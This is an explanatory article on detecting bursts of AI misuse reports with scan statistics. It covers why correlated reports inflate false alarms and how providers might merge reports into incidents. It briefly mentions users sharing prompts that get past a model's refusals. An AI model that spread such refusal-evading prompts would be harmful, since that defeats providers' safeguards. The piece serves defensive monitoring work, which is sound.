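# Detecting bursts of AI misuse reports with scan statistics when reports are correlated

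## Misuse reports and how a scan statistic searches them

A scan statistic finds clusters in counts. It takes daily counts of each kind of event, compares the totals for many overlapping groups of kinds and days with what past data would predict, and picks the group with the most surprising excess. *An up-to-date review of scan statistics* (Abolhassani and Prates, 2021) traces the modern form to a 1995 paper by Kulldorff and Nagarwalla, who wanted to find places with unusually many cases of a disease. Public health researchers have since used it on breast cancer, leukaemia and West Nile virus, and on daily hospital visits to try to catch outbreaks while they are still small.

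The same search can run on reports of AI misuse. A report is one record of misuse, such as a user's complaint, a flag from an automatic classifier, a referral from the police, or a news article. An incident is the underlying act or campaign, and it may produce one report or several hundred. A burst is a real, temporary rise in the rate of misuse in some part of the stream, such as a wave of fraud attempts in a few languages.

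### Who receives reports, and why speed matters

Providers, the companies that run the models, have the fullest set of reports. Users complain to them, their own classifiers flag conversations, and outsiders refer cases. Some of these reports now carry direct weight under European Union law. Since 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The provider of a general system that could foreseeably produce such material avoids the ban only if it has adequate safeguards, which must "correct observed or reported misuse". The preamble gives abuse detection and notice-and-action mechanisms (channels for notifying a provider of unlawful material) as examples.

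Public records of AI incidents are sparse. In October 2025, the crowdsourced AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, or between four and five reports per incident, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system that draws on a service processing more than 150,000 news articles a day and uses language models to pick out those about AI harm. The OECD's page gives the yield as only around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

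Both databases cover accidents as well as misuse, and neither is well suited to early warning. The OECD pipeline handles events one to four days old, but only after journalists have written about them. Delays can be far longer in the AI Incident Database, where Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for autonomous vehicles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that news-based collections also lean towards dramatic events reported in English. This is a serious drawback for detecting campaigns in other languages, such as Vietnamese. A provider's own stream of reports looks like a better place to run a scan.

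Providers need to detect misuse quickly because it can spread by imitation. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past a model's refusals can keep using it, and share it with others, until the provider notices. A provider that notices within two days can close accounts and repair the filter while the campaign is still running. But a wave of misuse is hard to notice when each reviewer sees only part of it. If reports of fraud rise by 60% across ten languages, and a different reviewer handles each language, every reviewer sees only a slightly busy day.

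### What the law requires

Regulators receive reports too, mostly of serious incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report such incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and quick action among the aims of this duty. Article 72 requires the same providers to monitor their systems after release under a written plan.

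Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026. That was the Act's general date of application, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and the July 2026 amendment did not change it for these two articles. The amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for the other, so it is unclear how many systems the two duties cover before then. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

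Separate rules apply to general-purpose models. In the EU, Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Measure 3.5 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, adds monitoring after release. In the United States, California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of frontier developers. Both require reports of catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, but neither requires the reports to be published. These were the rules in May 2026, when Mengesha and colleagues surveyed them and found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting specific to AI.

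Article 72 and Measure 3.5 both require providers to collect and analyse data, but neither prescribes a method of analysis. Mengesha and colleagues add that no validated methodology exists for monitoring AI after deployment. A provider could therefore satisfy the monitoring duty with a scan or a much cruder method. The reporting duties would not supply the data for a scan, because serious incidents in the legal sense should be rare and a scan needs daily counts.

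Recent statistical work on AI incidents has mostly studied changes over longer periods. Mengesha and colleagues compare harm and exposure between two periods, using 2024 and 2025 as their example. Abraham and colleagues fit a hidden Markov model (which infers unseen phases from a series) to autonomous-vehicle incidents, and a changepoint method to deepfake incidents after adjusting those counts for public attention. Methods like these can show that a type of harm has entered a new phase, but they are not designed to identify, on a given day, the group of categories in which a burst has just started. The experience with that problem comes from disease surveillance.

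### Cells, windows and the score

The smallest unit a scan counts is a cell, such as fraud reports in Portuguese on one day. In the original applications, each cell was a place, often a postal district, and the scan moved circles or rectangles across a map. For misuse reports, harm category, language, product or type of prompt can replace location, because the calculation uses only totals, not distances. A map also shows which cells are neighbours, so without one, someone has to decide which cells plausibly rise together.

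A window is a set of cells and consecutive days that the scan tests together as one possible burst. Neill (2009), in *Expectation-based scan statistics for monitoring spatial time series data*, uses windows that end today and range in length from one day to a fixed maximum, so that the scan can detect both sudden jumps and slow climbs. Each window has an observed count of reports, C, and an expected count, B, which is estimated from past data and is the number of reports the window would hold if nothing unusual were happening.

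In an invented example, a provider sorts its reports into five harm categories and ten languages, which gives 50 cells a day, and each cell normally receives 4 reports. The scan tests 200 windows, each made of ten cells on a single day, so the expected count in each window is 40 reports. One window covers fraud in all ten languages. Another covers all five categories in Spanish and Portuguese, and the two overlap in two cells. One day the fraud window contains 64 reports instead of 40, while the rest of the stream is about normal.

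To score a window, Neill compares two explanations of its counts. Under the first, every cell's count comes from a Poisson distribution (the standard model for independent events that occur at a steady rate) with its expected count as the mean. Under the second, the same unknown factor q, greater than 1, multiplies the expected count of every cell in the window. Dividing the probability of the data under the second explanation by its probability under the first cancels most of the terms and leaves

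e^((1 − q)B) × q^C.

Only the two totals B and C survive; how the reports fall among the cells inside the window makes no difference. The value of q that makes this ratio largest is C/B, the observed count over the expected one. Putting that value back in and taking the logarithm gives the score:

score = C ln(C/B) − (C − B) when C is greater than B, and 0 otherwise.

For the fraud window, q is 64/40, or 1.6, and the score is 64 × ln(1.6) − 24 = 6.08. Since e^6.08 is about 437, the day's count is about 437 times as probable under a rate 60% above normal as under the normal rate. The score depends on the size of the counts as well as the percentage excess. A window with 16 reports against an expected 10 also has a 60% excess but scores only 1.52, because an excess of that proportion is more likely to occur by chance when counts are small.

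This is the expectation-based scan, which compares a window with its own past. Kulldorff's version compares the rate inside the window with the rate outside it, so it takes the day's total as given.

### Why search so many windows

A simpler detector would test each cell separately, or test only the grand total. In the example, both would probably miss the burst. The 24 extra reports are spread over ten cells, so a typical fraud cell has 6 or 7 reports instead of 4, and a Poisson count with mean 4 reaches 6 or more on about one day in five. The total rises from 200 to about 224, which should happen by chance on roughly one day in twenty. Only a window close to the true shape of the burst includes most of the extra reports without also including many normal reports from other cells.

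Neill calls this the "curse of fixed partitions", and he measured how much it delays detection. He took a year of emergency-department visits for breathing complaints in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, averaging about 33 a day across 88 postal districts, and added simulated week-long outbreaks to the real counts, 1,000 for each of three sizes. With every method set to allow one false alarm a month, the finest scan detected outbreaks in 2.22 days on average. A fixed grid took 2.62 days at its best resolution and 3.29 days at its finest, because finer squares split each outbreak into pieces too small to notice.

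When an outbreak covered the whole county, however, watching the single total was quickest, at 1.84 days compared with 2.17 for the finest scan. The trial also suited the scan because the simulated outbreaks were compact patches on a map and the windows were rectangles on the same map. A misuse campaign may not fit the windows its detector searches. Searching every possible subset of cells would not solve this, because 50 cells form about a quadrillion subsets, most of them meaningless as descriptions of a campaign.

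### From the largest score to a p-value

The scan statistic is the largest score over all windows searched, here 6.08. Whether 6.08 is large enough for an alarm depends on how large the biggest score tends to be on an ordinary day, and with 200 windows it can be fairly large. If the provider tested each window separately at the usual 5% level, about ten would look significant on an average day with no burst. Early disease mapping had the same problem. Abolhassani and Prates describe a 1959 study of brain tumours that tested cities one at a time, and a 1987 method that drew thousands of circles on a map and marked clusters even where cases were scattered at random.

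A quick correction is to calculate the best window's p-value as if it were the only window, then multiply by the number of windows. When there is no burst and the counts are not too small, twice the score roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The p-value is half the tail probability because only excesses count. For a score of 6.08, this gives a one-window p-value of about 0.00024. Multiplying by 200 windows gives about 0.049, just under the conventional 0.05 limit, so the Poisson test raises an alarm. With one fewer report, the score would have been 5.62, too low for an alarm.

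That result is close enough for the approximation to matter. The exact Poisson probability of 64 or more reports when 40 are expected is 0.00029, which becomes 0.057 after multiplication and would fall just short. The multiplication errs in the other direction because it does not account for the overlap between windows. Windows that share cells tend to have high counts on the same days, so multiplying overstates how often at least one of them will score above the limit.

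Simulation deals with the overlap directly, and it is the standard way to get a p-value for a scan. For the example it would run as follows:

1. Draw an artificial count for each of the 50 cells from a Poisson distribution with mean 4.
2. Add up the cells in each of the 200 windows, score every window and keep only the largest score.
3. Repeat this 999 times, which gives 999 values of the scan statistic from days that contain no burst.
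4. Count how many of those values exceed 6.08, add 1, and divide by 1,000.

If 40 of the 999 artificial days score higher than the real one, the Monte Carlo p-value is (40 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.041. Adding 1 counts the real day among the 1,000, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.001. The 999 artificial scores form the reference distribution, which is used to convert any score into a p-value. Each artificial day uses the same 50 counts for all 200 windows, so the reference distribution already accounts for the overlap between windows, and the p-value does not have to be multiplied by the number of windows.

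The p-values are reliable only if the artificial days vary as much as real quiet days do. Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, notes that the Poisson model sets a count's variance equal to its mean, and that overdispersed counts, whose variance exceeds their mean, need a different distribution. A Poisson window that expects 40 reports has a standard deviation of about 6.3, so a count of 64 is nearly four standard deviations above the mean. If counts on the provider's real quiet days have a standard deviation of 10 or 12 instead, a count of 64 is much less surprising than these p-values suggest.

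## Why correlated reports cause false alarms

Counts follow the Poisson model only if events arrive independently and at the rate used to calculate the expected count. Misuse reports usually meet neither condition. One incident can produce several reports, and a news story can raise reporting in every category at once. Users also copy successful prompts from each other, and busy days often follow one another. These patterns make high counts on ordinary days more common than the Poisson model predicts. A scan that assumes Poisson counts therefore raises more false alarms, on days when the rate of misuse has not risen.

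The dispersion factor, φ, measures the extra variation. It is the variance of a count divided by its mean, so it equals 1 for a Poisson count. In the example, the window's expected count is 40 reports. If the standard deviation is 12.6, the variance is about 160 and φ is about 4.

### Several reports from one incident

Suppose a window contains m independent incidents on average, and each incident produces K reports, where K varies between incidents. The expected number of reports is then m × E[K], where E[K] is the average of K.

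To find the variance, sort the incidents by size. The number of incidents with exactly k reports is itself a Poisson count, so its variance equals its mean, which is m times the share of incidents of that size. Each of these incidents adds k reports, which multiplies the variance by k². The sum over all sizes is m × E[K²], and dividing it by the mean gives

φ = E[K²] / E[K].

If 80% of incidents yield one report and 20% yield six, then E[K] is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 and E[K²] is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 36 = 8, so φ is 8 / 2 = 4.

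This ratio, φ, is also the average size of the batch that a randomly chosen report belongs to. Ten typical incidents produce 20 reports, 12 of which come from batches of six. Because φ depends on the squares of the batch sizes, a rare large batch can contribute more to it than all the other batches combined. If one incident in a thousand produced 200 reports, φ would rise from 4 to about 22, while the average number of reports per incident would rise only from 2 to 2.2.

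φ can never be smaller than the average batch. For the AI Incident Database, that means a φ of at least 4.4 in any window long enough to hold whole batches. A provider that could recognise reports of the same incident could merge them before counting and remove this part of the variance.

Batches are harder to see when they spread over several cells. Suppose the reports from a fraud campaign fall at random into ten languages, so each report has a one-in-ten chance of landing in a given cell. The variance-to-mean ratio φ is then only 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3 in each cell, but it is still 4 in the window that contains all ten.

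### Swings that many cells share

News coverage of deepfakes may lead more users to complain. A new model may attract more users, and an updated classifier may flag more of the same conversations. Events like these raise the report rate in many cells at once.

A simple way to describe them is to multiply every expected count on a given day by the same random factor, which averages 1 and has a standard deviation of s. In a window with expected count μ, the rate then has a standard deviation of sμ. The variance of the count is the ordinary Poisson variance, which averages μ, plus the variance of the rate:

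variance = μ + s²μ², so φ = 1 + s²μ.

Here φ grows with the number of reports expected in the window. If s is 0.2, so that days typically run about 20% above or below expectation, φ is 1.16 for a cell expecting 4 reports, 2.6 for a window expecting 40, and 9 for the whole stream of 200. An analyst who checked only single cells would find them close to Poisson and could then badly underestimate how much the total varies.

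Health data show the effect of volume. In his empirical comparison of scan statistics, Neill gives the mean and standard deviation of daily sales of several products in Allegheny County. Thermometer sales averaged 41 a day and had a φ of 7.8. Cough and cold medicine averaged 2,428 a day and had a φ of 351. Yet if all the extra variance came from shared swings, s would be about 0.4 for both products. Nearly all of the difference in φ comes from the larger number of sales. (These values of s are too high as a guide to what a scan would face, because they include seasonal changes that a good forecast would remove.)

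Collecting more reports makes the Poisson test worse. With s at 0.2, the standard deviation of a stream of 200 reports a day is 21% of its mean. Ten times as many reports would reduce that only to 20%, whereas the Poisson model predicts a fall from 7% to 2%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) similarly concludes that, in screening systems in general, additional correlated observations provide less and less information but keep adding false positives.

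Predictable changes in the number of reports, such as a drop on Sundays, belong in the expected count. Leaving them out causes false alarms even when reports are independent. *Scan Statistics for Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes with Extreme-Value Calibration* (2026) explains that a test assuming a constant rate can flag a normally high rate as a cluster. The factor s covers only variation that the forecast doesn't predict.

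### Prompts that users copy

Statisticians model spread by imitation as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The key parameter is the branching ratio, n, which is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks, and economists use them for trades that set off other trades.

In Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015), in *Hawkes Processes*, the authors explain the process through family trees. Some events start on their own, at a steady rate λ. Each of these founders has n "children" on average, each child has n children of its own, and so on. As long as n is below 1, every family dies out eventually. The number of events in a long period t then has mean λt/(1 − n) and variance λt/(1 − n)³. Dividing one by the other gives

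φ = 1/(1 − n)².

The batch formula gives the same answer if each family counts as one batch. The average family size, E[S], is 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n). A family consists of its founder plus a smaller family for each of the founder's children, whose number is Poisson with mean n. By the batch argument, the variance of S is n × E[S²]. The variance also equals E[S²] − E[S]², and setting the two equal gives E[S²] = 1/(1 − n)³. Then E[S²]/E[S] is 1/(1 − n)², as before.

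If half of all misuse events are copies, n is 0.5 and φ is 4, the same as in the batch example. φ then rises steeply, to 25 at n = 0.8 and 100 at n = 0.9.

Those values apply to long windows. A one-day window catches only part of a family whose members appear over a week. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, show that the variance in a short window is always below the long-run value. The gap depends on the speed of copying. If n is 0.5, the average delay before a copy is two days, and the influence of each event fades exponentially, then the covariance formula from Laub and colleagues implies a φ of about 1.35 for a one-day window, 2.6 for a week and 3.6 for four weeks. For copying alone to produce a φ near 4 in a single day, most copies would have to appear within hours.

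The value of n for misuse is hard to guess. Hardiman and Bouchaud cite earlier estimates of n for price changes in US stock futures, which rose from about 0.25 in 1998 to 0.65 in 2010 and would correspond to φ of 1.8 and 8.2. They argue that n was close to 1 throughout, and that the estimates were too low because short windows miss the slow part of the response. Misuse prompts and futures prices have little in common, but the disagreement suggests that even a very large data set may not settle the value of n.

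At n = 0.5, small families of copies form and die out all the time, even in periods that everyone would call quiet. An alarm about one of these families counts as false, even though the misuse is real, because the provider learns from it only that users are copying each other as much as usual. A rise in n would be important new information. If n reached 1, the expected number of copies from a single prompt would be infinite in the model. In practice, the prompt would spread until the provider blocked it or interested users ran out.

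### Busy days that follow busy days

Delayed copying and week-long news stories both make neighbouring days similar. This matters because scans usually test windows of several days as well as single days. The Poisson model treats each day's count as independent, so high and low days should largely cancel out over a week, but they cancel out less if high days come in runs.

Let the correlation between counts on successive days be r, and suppose it falls geometrically, to r² at two days' distance, r³ at three, and so on. A window of L days contains L − k pairs of days that are k days apart. Compared with independent days, the variance of the total grows by a factor of

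1 + 2 × [(1 − 1/L)r + (1 − 2/L)r² + … + (1/L)r^(L−1)].

With r = 0.5 and seven days, this factor is 2.43, so a stream with a φ of 4 on single days would have a φ of about 9.7 over a week.

This factor shouldn't be applied to a φ that already includes it. In the copying example with a two-day delay, φ rises from 1.35 for a day to 2.6 for a week entirely because of correlation between days. A weekly window should therefore use 2.6 without the extra factor.

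Shared swings and persistence both raise φ most in large windows, so a Poisson scan will tend to pick windows that cover many cells and many days, even when there is no real burst. Its false alarms may look like broad, slowly building campaigns, which reviewers might find more convincing than a spike in one cell.

### What a φ of 4 does to the example

The fraud window had 64 reports instead of the expected 40. Its one-window p-value under the Poisson model was 0.00024, just low enough for an alarm. Suppose instead that φ is 4 for every window.

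The square root of twice the score, √(2 × 6.08) = 3.49, is roughly the number of Poisson standard deviations by which the count exceeds its mean. (Dividing the excess by the standard deviation gives 3.8, but the score corrects for Poisson counts varying further above their mean than below it.) Multiplying the variance by 4 doubles the standard deviation, so the count is only 1.74 standard deviations above its mean, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

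All these tail probabilities are normal approximations. For the batch example, we can calculate the exact value because the numbers of single reports and six-report batches are Poisson counts, with means of 16 and 4 respectively. The exact probability of 64 or more reports is 0.042, so the approximation works well here. It could be less accurate with rarer and larger batches.

At a p-value of 0.04, about 8 of the 200 windows pass the Poisson threshold on an ordinary day, whereas the Poisson model implies one window every 20 days. The number varies from day to day because windows that share cells tend to pass together, so some days have none and others have 20. Even so, if two windows share two of their ten cells on average, a rough calculation puts at least one window over the threshold on nine days in ten, which makes the alarm useless.

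Correlation raises the false-alarm rate this much because correcting for many windows moves the threshold far into the tail, where the Poisson model is most wrong. For a single window tested at the 5% level, a φ of 4 raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 21%, roughly fourfold. At the much stricter level needed for 200 windows, the same φ raises the rate about 170-fold.

Simulations of single tests agree with this arithmetic. *A cautionary note regarding count models of alcohol consumption* reports how often a Poisson test at the 5% level finds a difference between two groups when there is none. The rate was 47% when the variance was 8 times the mean and 58% when it was 14 times the mean, close to the 49% and 60% given by the normal approximation.

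### Why a varying rate fattens the upper tail

The example used a hand-picked value of φ. Loh and Zhu (2007), in *Accounting for Spatial Correlation in the Scan Statistic*, prove more generally that when the rate behind the counts varies at random, very high counts are more likely than under a Poisson distribution with the same mean, regardless of how the rate varies.

When the report rate varies from day to day, counts far above the mean become more likely, because high-rate days raise their probability more than low-rate days lower it. Suppose the fraud window's rate is 32 on half of all days and 48 on the other half, so it averages 40. At a steady rate of 40, the probability of 64 or more reports is 0.00029. On low-rate days, this probability falls almost to zero, which lowers the average by at most 0.00015. On high-rate days, it rises to about 0.016. The average over all days is 0.008,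 or 27 times the steady-rate figure.

Loh and Zhu also work out the case where the variation is very small. The added probability of reaching a count k is then proportional to the variance of the window's rate, multiplied by the Poisson probability of k − 2 minus that of k − 1. This difference is positive for any k more than one above the mean, because the Poisson probabilities are falling there. For a window expecting 40 reports, every threshold above 41 gives too many false alarms, and that range includes every realistic alarm threshold.

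Positive correlation between cells raises the variance of the window's rate. When the rates in the ten fraud cells swing by 20% together, the window's φ is 2.6. If the swings were independent, they would partly cancel and φ would be 1.16.

Loh and Zhu tested how much correlation affects a whole scan by simulating disease cases in the counties of New Mexico, using their 1991 populations. They multiplied each county's rate by a random factor with a standard deviation of 1% to 10%, which was more similar for nearby counties. The simulations contained no real clusters. For each combination of settings, they made 1,000 data sets, ran the standard Kulldorff scan on each, and recorded the p-value of the top cluster.

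About 1% of the p-values were 0.01 or less without the random factor, as they should be. Adding the factor raised that share to as much as 80%, and to as much as 7% even with only 1% variation in the rates. The scan also gave too many small p-values when county rates varied independently, though somewhat fewer than when the rates in nearby counties varied together.

These percentages do not transfer directly to a stream of 200 reports a day. The formula for shared swings gives a harmless φ of 1.02 for a 1% variation in a window expecting 200 cases. For a 1% variation to raise false alarms sevenfold, the simulated windows must have held several thousand cases. The result applies better to a very large provider, whose classifiers might flag thousands of conversations a day. At that volume, even tiny errors in the expected counts would set off alarms.

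Loh and Zhu also found that false alarms became less frequent again when the correlation reached across the whole state, because counts in all the counties rose and fell together. Kulldorff's scan compares counts inside a window with counts outside it, so a rise everywhere hardly affects it. This finding transfers even less well to the expectation-based scan in the example, where a 20% rise across the whole stream raises the score of every window at once. A provider that uses this scan should worry more about swings in the whole stream than Loh and Zhu's results suggest.

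Zhang, Zhang and Lin (2012), in *Spatial scan statistics with overdispersion*, also found in simulations that the Poisson scan raises too many false alarms. In infant mortality data from Jiangxi, China, the Poisson scan detected a secondary cluster that disappeared once they allowed for the extra variance. *Scan Statistics Adjusted for Global Spatial Autocorrelation* (2022) adds that correlation also makes real clusters harder to find, so a provider with correlated reports will miss more bursts and raise more false alarms.

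Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Michailidis (2026), in *Fast localization of anomalous patches in spatial data under dependence*, cite the 2007 result as important in practice, but still know of only a few methods that allow for dependence when detecting anomalous patches.

### Why Monte Carlo testing does not fix the p-values

Some users of scan statistics believe that simulation removes the need to adjust for overdispersion. In *Detection of Clostridium difficile infection clusters, using the temporal scan statistic*, Faires, Pearl and colleagues (2014) scanned 86 infections over four and a half years in a Canadian community hospital, using a Poisson model and 9,999 simulated data sets. They argued that their p-values were correct without a parameter for overdispersion because they were "based on Monte-Carlo hypothesis testing rather than distributional assumptions".

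Simulation accounts for overlapping windows, but the usual Poisson scan draws its artificial counts as if every case were independent. These artificial days contain no batches, shared swings or copying, so their highest scores are lower than those of real quiet days. Increasing the number of artificial days from 999 to 9,999 doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong reference distribution.

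Independence was a poor assumption for the hospital data because *C. difficile* spreads between patients. When Faires and colleagues analysed infection rates by season and year, they were concerned about overdispersion and chose a negative binomial model, which allows the variance to exceed the mean. Their 15 significant clusters are not necessarily false alarms, because a hospital wants to know about infections that spread from patient to patient, and three of the clusters matched an outbreak staff had already identified. But the p-values do not measure how often a hospital with its usual amount of transmission would produce such clusters.

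They also wrote that no version of the scan used the negative binomial distribution, although Neill had cited one five years earlier. A more recent study, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Crowdsourced Data to Detect Established Tick Populations*, took the other approach with data closer to user complaints, using ticks that members of the public in Quebec had submitted. After a test showed that the counts were overdispersed, the study used a negative binomial scan, citing Loh and Zhu on the risk of false clusters.

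The best test of the Monte Carlo argument is to run the scan on real data from days without known outbreaks. Neill did this with 281 days of emergency-department visits and 377 days of drugstore sales. He calculated a p-value for each day from 100 simulated data sets and counted the days that were significant at the 0.05 level. If the argument were right, about 5% of days would be significant in every real data set. The table shows his results for the expectation-based Poisson scan with four ways of setting the expected count. The φ values are calculated from his means and standard deviations.

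| Daily data | Mean per day | φ of the daily total | Days significant at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 34 | 2.0 | 6–7% |
| Thermometers | 41 | 7.8 | 14–16% |
| Anti-fever medicine | 1,322 | 59 | 33–42% |
| Cough and cold medicine | 2,428 | 351 | 35–52% |

The more overdispersed the data, the more false alarms there were. Kulldorff's scan did no better on cough and cold medicine, where between 28% and 57% of days were significant. Unrecorded outbreaks may explain some of these days, but they are unlikely to explain a third or half of all days. Forecast errors explain some of the false alarms. For cough and cold medicine, adjusting the expected count for season and day of the week reduced the share of significant days from 52% to 35%, which is still seven times what it should be.

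Emergency visits are the exception, with a rate close to 5% despite a φ of 2 for the daily total. They averaged only 0.4 visits per postal district a day, so most windows were probably too small for shared swings to matter. Someone who tested the Monte Carlo argument only on data like these would conclude it was sound. A provider could make the same mistake by testing a scan on one rare category of misuse and then extending it to the whole stream.

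Poor p-values also slowed detection. Neill added simulated outbreaks to these data, again allowing each method one false alarm a month. For cough and cold medicine, the scan took an average of 6.4 days to detect an outbreak when it used p-values from 100 simulations, and 4.2 days when it used the raw score. So many ordinary days already had the lowest possible p-value, 1 in 101, that the p-value could not distinguish an outbreak from them. With 1,000 simulations, the average was still 6.2 days.

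## Choosing what to count and how to group it

In the batch example, merging reports of the same incident would remove all the extra variance. A provider's first decision is therefore whether to count reports, accounts or incidents.

Suppose the 64 fraud reports came from 16 incidents with one report each and 8 incidents with six reports each, which makes 24 incidents. On an average day, the window's 40 reports come from 16 single-report incidents and 4 six-report incidents, so the expected count is 20. The score falls from 6.08 to

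24 × ln(24/20) − (24 − 20) = 0.38.

A Poisson count with mean 20 is 24 or more on about one day in five, so the scan raises no alarm. The scan also needs no correction for batches, because the incidents in this example are independent.

The smaller counts make the scan look less sensitive. With 200 windows, a window that expects 20 incidents needs 38 to raise an alarm, which is a rise of 90%. The raw reports needed a rise of only 60%, but they reached that level on many ordinary days. (Correcting the raw reports for batches would delay detection more than merging does.)

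A more serious problem is that merging discards the size of each incident. In the example, the number of six-report incidents doubled from 4 to 8, which could easily be chance on a single day. If the doubling continued for a week, there would be 56 large incidents instead of 28, and counting only those would give a score of 10.8. Counting incidents of all sizes together would give 168 instead of 140, for a score of only 2.6.

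Whether the number of reports about an incident matters depends on their source. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, notes that incidents with more reports are typically more damaging or more sensational. Six complaints about a scam may come from six victims, but an incident may be covered in six articles only because the story is entertaining. A provider could record how many reports each incident has and scan the incidents with many reports as a separate stream.

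Counting accounts is a compromise between counting reports and counting incidents. If each flagged account counts at most once a day in each cell, one busy account cannot produce a spike, and nobody has to decide where a campaign begins and ends. But a person with fifty flagged accounts is still counted fifty times.

### How many reports an incident produces

The AI Incident Database averages 4.4 reports per incident, but the number varies widely between types of harm. In the subsets that Abraham and colleagues studied, 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents had 565 reports, or 7.5 each, while 296 deepfake incidents had 1,114, or 3.8 each. Since φ cannot be smaller than the average number of reports per incident, raw report counts would have a φ of at least 7.5 for vehicles and 3.8 for deepfakes, so a single correction is unlikely to suit either type.

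These are ratios of news articles to events, and the ratios for a provider's complaints and classifier flags may be very different. The provider can estimate its own ratio by having reviewers link a few hundred reports to events by hand.

Merging reports of the same incident cannot recover incidents that nobody reported. Abraham and colleagues compared the database's monthly vehicle incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California's motor vehicle department. The correlation was 0.12, and it never rose above 0.20 when they allowed for delays of up to six months. Counting incidents removes repeated coverage, but the press still decides which collisions enter the database.

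### Rules for merging reports

The easiest step is to merge reports whose text is identical after a program strips out links and formatting. This catches repeated submissions and syndicated articles. It wrongly merges unrelated complaints if the report form offers ready-made sentences, and it leaves two victims' descriptions of the same scam separate.

Near-duplicate matching can catch some of those descriptions. It often uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested this on 3,805 reports that editors of the AI Incident Database had already linked to 815 incidents. For each of 475 test reports, they ranked the incidents by similarity. Word matching put the right incident in the top three 58% of the time. The best embedding model, trained on other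 linked reports, did so 98% of the time, or 77% when given only titles.

Every report in that test belonged to an existing incident, so the results don't show how often the system would attach the first report of a new incident to an old one. For a scan, that mistake is worse than a missed link, because the new incident disappears from the count.

Text matching is also riskier for classifier flags than for complaints or articles. Two similar complaints may well describe the same event, but a flag contains the prompt itself, so ten unrelated users who copy a prompt will produce ten nearly identical flags. Merging them would count a spreading technique as one incident and hide the burst. It is safer to merge similar flags only if something else connects them, such as an account or a victim.

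A shared account or payment card is good evidence that reports are connected. But grouping reports this way wrongly merges the customers of an app developer whose single account carries traffic from thousands of people, and it splits a campaign whose operator uses many accounts and cards. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) show in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that clustering similar conversations can pool weak signals across accounts.

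Merging by reporter deals with organisations that send cases in bulk. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a tip line for suspected child sexual exploitation. Its count of reports linked to generative AI rose 22-fold, from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services and contained no actionable information. NCMEC has also published a 2025 total of "more than 400,000", which is roughly the number left after excluding the Amazon reports. That is a sixfold increase from 2024.

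Counting each reporter only once a day would undercount misuse, because a single police referral may list many unrelated offenders. It would also count the same act more than once if different people reported it. Giving each bulk reporter its own cell avoids the undercount and keeps its reports from obscuring everyone else's.

For news articles, the natural unit is the event they cover. The OECD monitor starts with clusters of articles that a news service, Event Registry, has grouped by event. Language models classify each cluster and then each article in it as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated, and the cluster takes the most common label among its articles. The system then compares the event's summary with those already in the monitor, picks the ten most similar by their embeddings, and uses a language model to check whether any of them belongs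 with the new event. If none does, it creates a new entry.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. According to the OECD, later articles are likely to form a separate event, so a trial or an official inquiry months later could count as new misuse. By contrast, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to attach a later lawsuit or regulator's response to the original incident.

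### Where one incident ends

Even careful editors cannot always say what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of disinformation campaigns, which contain many separate harmful events but keep changing and have no clear end. The 2026 guide lets editors record both a campaign and a notable event within it, and attach the same report to both. That makes sense for an archive, but a scan that used both records would count the event twice.

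For a daily scan, the simplest rule is to count each incident once, on the day its first report arrives and in the cell where that report falls. Atherton and McGregor prefer to date incidents by when the harm occurred, which would leave the most recent days always incomplete. Under the first-report rule, though, a month-long campaign counts only on the day it is first reported, however much it grows. A provider that wants to follow the growth should also count the accounts involved each day.

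Any change to the merging rule can look like a change in misuse. Total reports to NCMEC's tip line fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. According to the campaign group Fight the New Drug, NCMEC attributes part of the fall to a new feature that bundles reports of viral content. After such a change, the provider has to apply the new rule to its past data, or the expected counts will be too high and the scan will miss bursts.

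Past reports can also be grouped using information that arrived later. Two reports that look unrelated today may turn out next week to share a payment card and be merged. If past counts include these late merges, today will look slightly busier than it is, because its count can't include them yet. Storing each day's count as it stood that evening, and calculating expected counts from those, avoids the bias.

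### Windows from a tree of categories

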